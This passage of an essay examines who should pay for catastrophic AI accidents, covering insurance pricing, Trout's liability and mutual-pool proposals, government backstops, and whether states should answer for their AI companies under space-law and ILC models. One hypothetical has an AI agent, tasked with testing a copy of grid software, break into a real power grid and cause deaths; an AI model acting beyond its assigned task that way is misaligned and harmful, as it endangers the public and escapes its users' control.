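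The insurer needs capital to pay for bad years, and its investors want a return on that capital. At 8% a year, the return is $16 million on $200 million of capital and $800 million on $10 billion. The premium per hospital therefore rises from $116,000 to $900,000, though the average hospital is no more likely to suffer a loss.

Insurers' record with unfamiliar disasters is mixed. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they covered terrorism in ordinary American business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then withdrew cover or raised prices sharply. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

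Insurers did better with nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, whereas a government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have recognised even when data are poor, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. Many people have already thought of possible AI catastrophes, though perhaps not of the one that will happen.

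### Insurers as regulators

Trout has written two main papers on whether insurers could make frontier AI safer. The earlier one, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes adapting the nuclear liability system. A developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

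He expects that insurers in such a system would need to study how AI systems fail and inspect the developers, because there are so few accidents to learn from. They would probably have to combine their money in a single pool to offer enough cover. The pool could fund safety research without the risk of a competing insurer copying the results, and customers who disliked its safety advice could not go elsewhere.

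The 2025 article is more cautious about when this happens. Insurance reduces harm only if something already makes companies too careless and insurers can reduce that carelessness by more than insurance adds through moral hazard. Trout thinks insurers are most likely to succeed with rare, large accidents that injure strangers. Customers already punish companies that sell unsafe products by buying from someone else, and a few large policies justify closer inspection than thousands of small ones.

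Trout favours specialist insurers and mutuals, which are owned by their customers, because both tend to know the industry well. He also thinks strict liability works better with insurance than negligence does. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping a developer hide evidence of carelessness or by keeping industry standards low. Under strict liability, the main way to reduce claims is to reduce accidents, though a developer could still hide its role in one.

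He concludes that insurers could do a lot of good in frontier AI but won't without government intervention. A law that required many AI companies to carry about $100 million of general cover would achieve little. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

He recommends requiring only the few leading developers to buy insurance against named catastrophic risks, with limits of at least $2 billion. They could not use their own subsidiaries as insurers. Governments would encourage them to form a mutual insurer, and would threaten to make the insurance industry create a pool if the developers refused. By contrast, the ARCH Act would impose unlimited liability for AI catastrophes without requiring any insurance.

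Trout's employer insures AI risks and could profit from such a law, although it didn't fund the article. His proposal also depends on insurers judging which developer's technology is safer, which he concedes they may struggle to do. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff raise this objection based on experience with cyber insurance. Trout answers that insurers can still require particular safeguards and charge companies more for operating on a larger scale. Pricing by scale would discourage excessive activity, but a developer would have no reason to spend $10 million on a precaution its insurer couldn't recognise.

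### Whether caps and pools subsidise risk

Trout defended a cap in 2024 partly because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. A cap well above the developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, puts more money at stake than unlimited liability without insurance. This argument holds for a startup, but a cap that suits a startup can greatly reduce the liability of a much richer developer. With a 0.01% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, a developer worth $300 billion expects to lose $30 million a year under unlimited liability, but only $2 million under a $20 billion cap.

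He also argued that raising the cap far above $200 billion would reduce AI companies' activity without making them more careful. He offered little evidence for this, and it is a weak objection because the law should reduce activities whose expected harm exceeds their benefits.

Mutual pools have a different weakness, which is that each member receives only a share of the savings from its own precautions. Suppose five developers share the cost of every accident equally, and one of them could spend $10 million a year to halve the annual risk of a $2 billion accident from 4% to 2%. That developer would save only $8 million a year, so it wouldn't spend the money. The other four would together save $32 million a year, which gives them a strong reason to insist that it does. With 95 members, the developer's own saving would fall to about $400,000 a year.

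Peer pressure has worked in the nuclear industry. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and shares what it learns. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute reported the problem to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two top executives lost their jobs. But electricity companies rarely competed for customers at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete directly and would be reluctant to let each other examine unreleased models. An independent insurer with its own engineers and strict confidentiality rules could do the inspections instead.

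A free government backstop has the clearest drawbacks. Under a launch-style scheme, the developer with $300 million of assets insures the first $500 million and the government pays the other $1.5 billion. Safety work saves the developer $10 million in premiums and costs $10 million, so it has no particular reason to do it. Even with the work, its costs are only $20 million, so it goes ahead with a release that earns $35 million but leaves society $15 million worse off. The government's expected payments are $30 million a year if the developer does the safety work and $60 million if it doesn't.

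Tran questions whether public money should support private AI risks, since AI companies do not clearly provide a public good, whereas vaccination does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a backstop can bring private insurers into a market they would otherwise avoid, and that the government can ask for security standards and premiums in return. Price-Anderson and the federal terrorism insurance scheme that followed the 2001 attacks both increased private cover. But the terrorism scheme recovers money at flat rates after an attack, and Trout cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful.

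The government's layer would weaken the developer's incentives less if the developer had to pay for it. In the example, a government premium of $60 million for a careless release and $30 million for a careful one would restore the right incentives. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes charging developers this way for risks too large for private insurers, and using the money to match developers' contributions to safety research. Setting the premium would require the same uncertain estimates as Weil's punitive damages. An overestimate could stop useful work, and governments have often struggled to charge enough even for flood insurance, where the risks are much better understood.

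For the worst outcomes, the fee could only act as a tax on risk. Trout points out that governments are themselves judgment-proof against an existential catastrophe, so no public fund could compensate the victims.

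## Making states answer for their AI companies

Governments that provide financial backing for nuclear operators or launch companies do so by choice, mostly under their own laws. The Liability Convention goes further by making a launching State liable to other countries. Countries negotiating a similar treaty for AI would first have to decide which state pays.

### Finding the launching State

A rocket launches once, from one place, but a company trains, releases and updates an AI model over time, and customers run it in many countries at once. A treaty could plausibly hold responsible the state where the developer has its headquarters, where it trained the model, where the data centre running the model is located, or where the deployer is.

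Suppose a developer headquartered in state E trains a model in state A, where electricity is cheap. A data centre in state B runs the model. A user in state C asks an agent to look for weaknesses in a test copy of power-grid software. The agent breaks into the real grid in state D and shuts it down. Power transformers burn out, and several hospital patients die.

| State that pays | In this case | When several states pay | When no foreign state pays |
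|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's headquarters | E | Companies in different countries built the model in stages | The developer has moved to a country outside the treaty |
| Training | A | The training run used data centres in several countries | A has not joined the treaty |
| Data centre running the model | B | Copies in several countries took part | The model ran in D |
| Deployer | C | Users in several countries gave the agents their tasks | The user is in D, or nobody can find out where the user is |

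Under the data-centre rule, the state that owes the money may depend on which computers were free, because a cloud company can move work between countries in seconds. Iceland, which hosts data centres and has an annual output of less than $50 billion, could owe D many times that because an agent happened to run there.

The deployer rule makes C pay for a failure that its user may not have caused and that its government had little chance to prevent. A poor country whose citizens use foreign models would owe compensation for harm caused by systems it has no power to inspect.

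E is in a better position to prevent the accident. It can license the developer, inspect it and make it repay what the state has paid to victims. A has some of the same powers during training, but it may have provided little more than land and electricity. The headquarters rule therefore looks best, with the state where training took place as a fallback if the developer moves to a country outside the treaty.

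A treaty could also copy the Liability Convention and make all four states jointly and severally liable. D could then collect everything from the richest of them. But nearly every country has data centres or AI users and would therefore risk unlimited liability by joining. D might also be liable itself if a few of the agents had run on computers in D. The exclusion for a state's own nationals would then prevent D's citizens from using the treaty against D, and the other states would argue that D should bear part of the loss.

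#### If the developer publishes the weights

Suppose the developer had instead published the model's weights, and the user in C had downloaded them and run the agent at home. The data-centre and deployer rules would both make C responsible. If the user lived in D, both rules would make D responsible for its own blackout.

Under the headquarters and training rules, D could still claim against a foreign state. Space law similarly keeps a launching State liable for a satellite it can no longer steer. But a satellite can fall only once, while anyone can copy and alter a published model for years, so E would have a strong reason to ban the publication of powerful models or to insist on a time limit like the five-year one in the ARCH Act's open-weights clause.

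The training rule might also add a sixth country to the list if a group there used further training to remove the model's safeguards before the user downloaded it. The treaty would need to define how much further training makes a country liable, and developers would soon learn to stay below that limit.

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, suggests a worldwide requirement that an AI system's conduct remain traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state. This would reduce the number of accidents that leave victims with no one to sue. It would work best for models that run on a company's own servers, since somebody who downloads a model can ignore the requirement.

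### What states already owe each other

Chesterman calls the Liability Convention an "interesting model" but explains that, without such a treaty, states have a much weaker obligation. A state is responsible for AI systems that exercise governmental authority on its behalf, even if they exceed their instructions. A state is not normally responsible for what private systems do, but it must exercise due diligence to prevent serious harm to other countries and notify them if harm threatens.

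The classic case concerns a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes drifted across the border and damaged land in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for the damage since 1932. In 1941 it added that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, when there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

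The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, turned this idea into a general duty in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). Under Article 3, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles cover both activities with a high chance of significant harm and activities with a low chance of disaster. Many people would put frontier AI in the second group.

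Article 3 requires a state to regulate diligently, not to guarantee that accidents won't happen. If E regulated its developer diligently and the blackout happened anyway, E has met its obligation. Existing law is therefore closer to fault liability than to the space treaty's absolute rule, but the test is whether the government took enough care, rather than whether the company did.

Two disputes help show how much care a government owes. After chemicals from a Sandoz plant polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry diligently enough. In the *Alabama* arbitration, the United States complained that Britain had let a Confederate warship leave a British shipyard during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that a neutral country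 also had a duty to amend inadequate laws. By the same reasoning, E could not excuse itself by saying its statutes gave it no power over AI developers.

The articles may not apply to AI. They cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", and the Commission explains that the activity itself must have a physical quality from which the harm flows. An explosives depot easily meets that test, but an agent sending commands over the internet may not, even if the commands burn out transformers. D could reply that the Commission adopted the test to exclude disputes about monetary and social policy, which have little in common with a blackout. The articles would be much harder to apply to data theft, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face.

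It is also unclear which state owes the duty. If several states could claim authority over an activity, the Commission gives priority to the state where the activity takes place. That suggests state A owes the duty for a dangerous training run and state B for a dangerous use of the model, although state E has more influence over the developer. But the Commission expects states that share jurisdiction to comply individually and, where appropriate, together.

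#### The 2006 principles

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) cover accidents that happen despite due diligence. The Commission considered making states pay, but found that they had accepted such liability "essentially in the case of outer space activities". It put the main burden on the operator, whoever commands or controls the activity when the accident happens.

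The Centre for International Law reproduces the full text of the *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006). Under Principle 4, each state should make operators liable without proof of fault and require them to carry insurance or other financial security. In some cases it should also require an industry fund. If the money runs out, the state where the activity takes place should ensure that more is available. Principle 6 gives foreign victims access to that state's courts on terms at least as good as those for local victims.

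These principles would help D where the space treaty might not, because they define damage to include the reasonable cost of responding to an accident. Canada had to argue that point over Cosmos 954. But the definition of an operator is hard to apply to AI. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer and the user both have some control. If the user has downloaded the weights, the developer has no control and might owe nothing.

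None of this binds D's opponents as a treaty would. The Commission recommended a convention based on the 2001 articles (United Nations General Assembly, *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm*, 2006). Pemmaraju, who led the Commission's work on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the Assembly only took note of the articles. By July 2015, they had not led to a UN treaty (United Nations, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*). The Commission framed the 2006 text as non-binding principles from the start, partly so that states could accept it without harmonising their legal systems.

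Wedenig's *State Responsibility for AI-enabled Space Activities* (2025) questions the Commission's decision to separate liability for lawful activities from responsibility for breaking international law. Under this separation, D has a legal claim if E was careless, but can cite little more than a recommendation if E was careful.

### A duty to regulate catastrophic risk

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They start with the precautionary principle, as set out in the 1992 Rio Declaration, where governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Courts and treaties have since applied similar reasoning to public health, and Druzin and colleagues would extend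 it to AI.

They also draw on the right to life. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, but they require states to protect people from private threats. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, requires states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody has died. In a case against Australia, it considered dangers from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also said that a state can be responsible for significant harm abroad from activities on its own territory. On this view, E would have to license and supervise its developer to protect people in D as well as its own citizens.

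Several of these steps are open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of international law, and some confine it to the environment. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. Druzin and colleagues also suggest that developers should have to prove their products safe, but in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds in a dispute over pulp mills.

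The argument is more convincing as a reason to assess and supervise AI than as a source of compensation. Druzin and colleagues say that states must provide an effective remedy, including redress for victims, but a state could meet that duty by letting victims sue the developer instead of paying them itself. Enforcement would also be difficult, because the United States does not accept individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee and China has not ratified the treaty the committee monitors.

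### Lessons from other compensation schemes

Tran looks for models outside space law and finds that each suits a different kind of accident. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines regardless of fault. They could reach victims in war zones and countries with weak courts, and they protected manufacturers from lawsuits around the world. The International Monetary Fund is a model for fast-moving crises, in which governments act together because delay would hurt them all. International efforts on climate change show how hard it is to agree on payment for slow, diffuse harm.

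The vaccine scheme looks attractive for someone like the hospital patient whose allergy record was missing, who needs money quickly and may never find out what went wrong. But governments set it up because they wanted manufacturers to supply vaccines fast in an emergency. Tran thinks the case for public money in AI is stronger when a government develops or deploys the system itself, or works closely with the company that does.

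Tran also thinks it is nearly infeasible for AI law to copy nuclear law and place all liability on one party, because many companies contribute to a system and small ones could not pay. This seems too pessimistic for the most capable models, since only a few companies train them and the ARCH Act names the developer as the party that pays. Tran's concern is more persuasive for a medical chatbot that a small firm in Southeast Asia builds on a free American model.

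Nuclear law also shows how separate groups of countries can leave gaps in liability. The Paris and Vienna conventions operated independently until the late 1980s, so an accident in a member of one did not automatically create liability to victims in a member of the other. China joined neither. Separate American and Chinese AI regimes could leave similar gaps.

Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to seriously hinder any agreement on liability or insurance. Each wants to stay ahead, distrusts the other's secrecy and may prefer to let foreigners bear the cost of accidents. Tran therefore does not propose a specific institution. But rivalry alone cannot explain a failure to agree, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Liability Convention during the Cold War.

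### Conditions in 1972 and now

A treaty limited to AI developers would have few potential defendants, because a handful of companies, in even fewer countries, train frontier models today. Space launches were similarly concentrated in 1972, when two governments conducted most of them. Extending the treaty to deployers would raise the number of potential defendants to millions.

Governments could also see what their rivals were doing in space, because launches show up on radar. A foreign government can see a large data centre by satellite, but it can't tell which model is training inside or what an agent is doing.

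Registration reinforced this advantage. States had been reporting launches to the United Nations for a decade before the Liability Convention. Governments could fairly easily create a register of frontier models, since there are so few, but D could not tell from it whose agent had entered its grid.

Reciprocity gives states less reason to accept liability for AI than it did for satellites. American and Soviet satellites passed over both countries, so each government could imagine being the victim. The United States and China are also exposed to each other's AI. But most frontier developers are American, and people around the world use their models, so the United States would expect to pay far more often than it collected. Countries without frontier developers would gain the most from a treaty but have the least to offer in return.

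The worst AI accidents that experts discuss would also do much more damage than even a reactor falling on a city. A trillion-dollar loss is about a fifth of the US federal government's annual revenue. Unlimited liability was easier to accept when governments thought they would rarely have to pay much.

Military secrecy did not prevent agreement in 1972. The Convention covers military satellites, and the Soviet Union could pay for Cosmos 954 without explaining how its radar worked. An accident with a military AI system would be more sensitive. D might not know whether the blackout was a mistake or a deliberate attack. E might fear that accepting a claim would reveal a secret cyber operation or lead to demands to examine a classified model.

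The Liability Convention excludes a state's own citizens, which would also matter more for AI. Debris from orbit can land almost anywhere, so most potential victims are foreigners. But many victims of American AI will be American, and a similar treaty would leave them to seek compensation in American courts. An Australian might then receive compensation without anyone proving fault, while an American with the same injury had to prove negligence. Congress would find that hard to defend. The 2006 principles avoid the problem by applying the same rules to victims of every nationality.

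### Whether states should pay

A large government can pay for accidents that would bankrupt a company, and it can borrow the money quickly. Having to pay also gives it a reason to prevent them. The developer described earlier has $300 million of assets and a 4% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion accident. If the victims are abroad and its government must compensate them but can recover only the $300 million, an accident would cost taxpayers $1.7 billion, for an expected loss of $68 million a year. Requiring $10 million of safety work would halve the expected loss to $34 million a year.

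Spacefaring countries passed licensing laws after they became liable for private launches, which suggests governments respond to such incentives. But they respond less reliably than an insurer would. The accident may happen after the ministers who approved the model have left office, and ministers may care more about keeping a leading AI company in the country than about an expected saving of $34 million.

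State liability would help foreigners most. Without it, a victim in D might have to hire lawyers in E and find out which company's agent caused the blackout, and a poor victim might never sue. A claim between governments would spare victims that expense and work, and a government is harder to ignore than an individual. But D might not press the claim if it relied on E for defence or trade. Access to E's courts under rules like the 2006 principles would give victims a remedy even if D did not act.

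The main objection is that taxpayers in E would pay for a private company's accident while its shareholders kept the profits from the model, and that the company would take less care. A treaty could meet much of this objection by requiring states to recover what they pay from the company and to make companies carry insurance. The Liability Convention leaves both to national law. Taxpayers would still bear any loss above the company's assets and insurance.

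Getting states to consent is the more serious obstacle. A treaty without the United States and China would not cover most frontier developers, but both governments could face enormous claims if they joined. They might be persuaded to join if awards were binding only when the parties agreed, as under the Liability Convention. However, such awards would be least reliable for huge losses, where state liability is most attractive.

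A narrower agreement has a better chance of being adopted. States could promise to make their own developers liable without proof of fault, require insurance, open their courts to foreign victims and pay a limited amount if the insurance ran out. Such an agreement would resemble the 2006 principles and the nuclear treaties more than the space treaty. It would compensate the victims of a serious blackout reasonably well, but victims of a catastrophe would still bear much of the loss.

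### Liability in current diplomacy

Recent diplomacy has focused on preventing accidents and sharing warnings. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help a government work out whether a blackout was an accident, but the reported arrangement includes nothing on compensation for the damage.

France published the Paris Call two months later. Its signatories affirm a "common responsibility" for building safe AI (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026) and add that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Responsibility here means a shared task, whereas liability would require the signatories to say which of them owes money when the task goes wrong.

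The reported commitments also focus on prevention. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the document lacked effective enforcement. The United States and China did not sign. President Emmanuel Macron came closest to addressing liability when he said that participants in earlier talks in Paris had backed accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Accountability could equally mean damages, fines or a duty to publish test results.

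On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year is probably too short to negotiate compensation rules but could be enough to agree on a general principle. Space law developed in that order. In 1963 the General Assembly declared launching states liable for damage to other countries, four years before the Outer Space Treaty and nine before the Liability Convention. None of the commitments reported from Paris or the talks between Washington and Beijing goes as far as the 1963 declaration.
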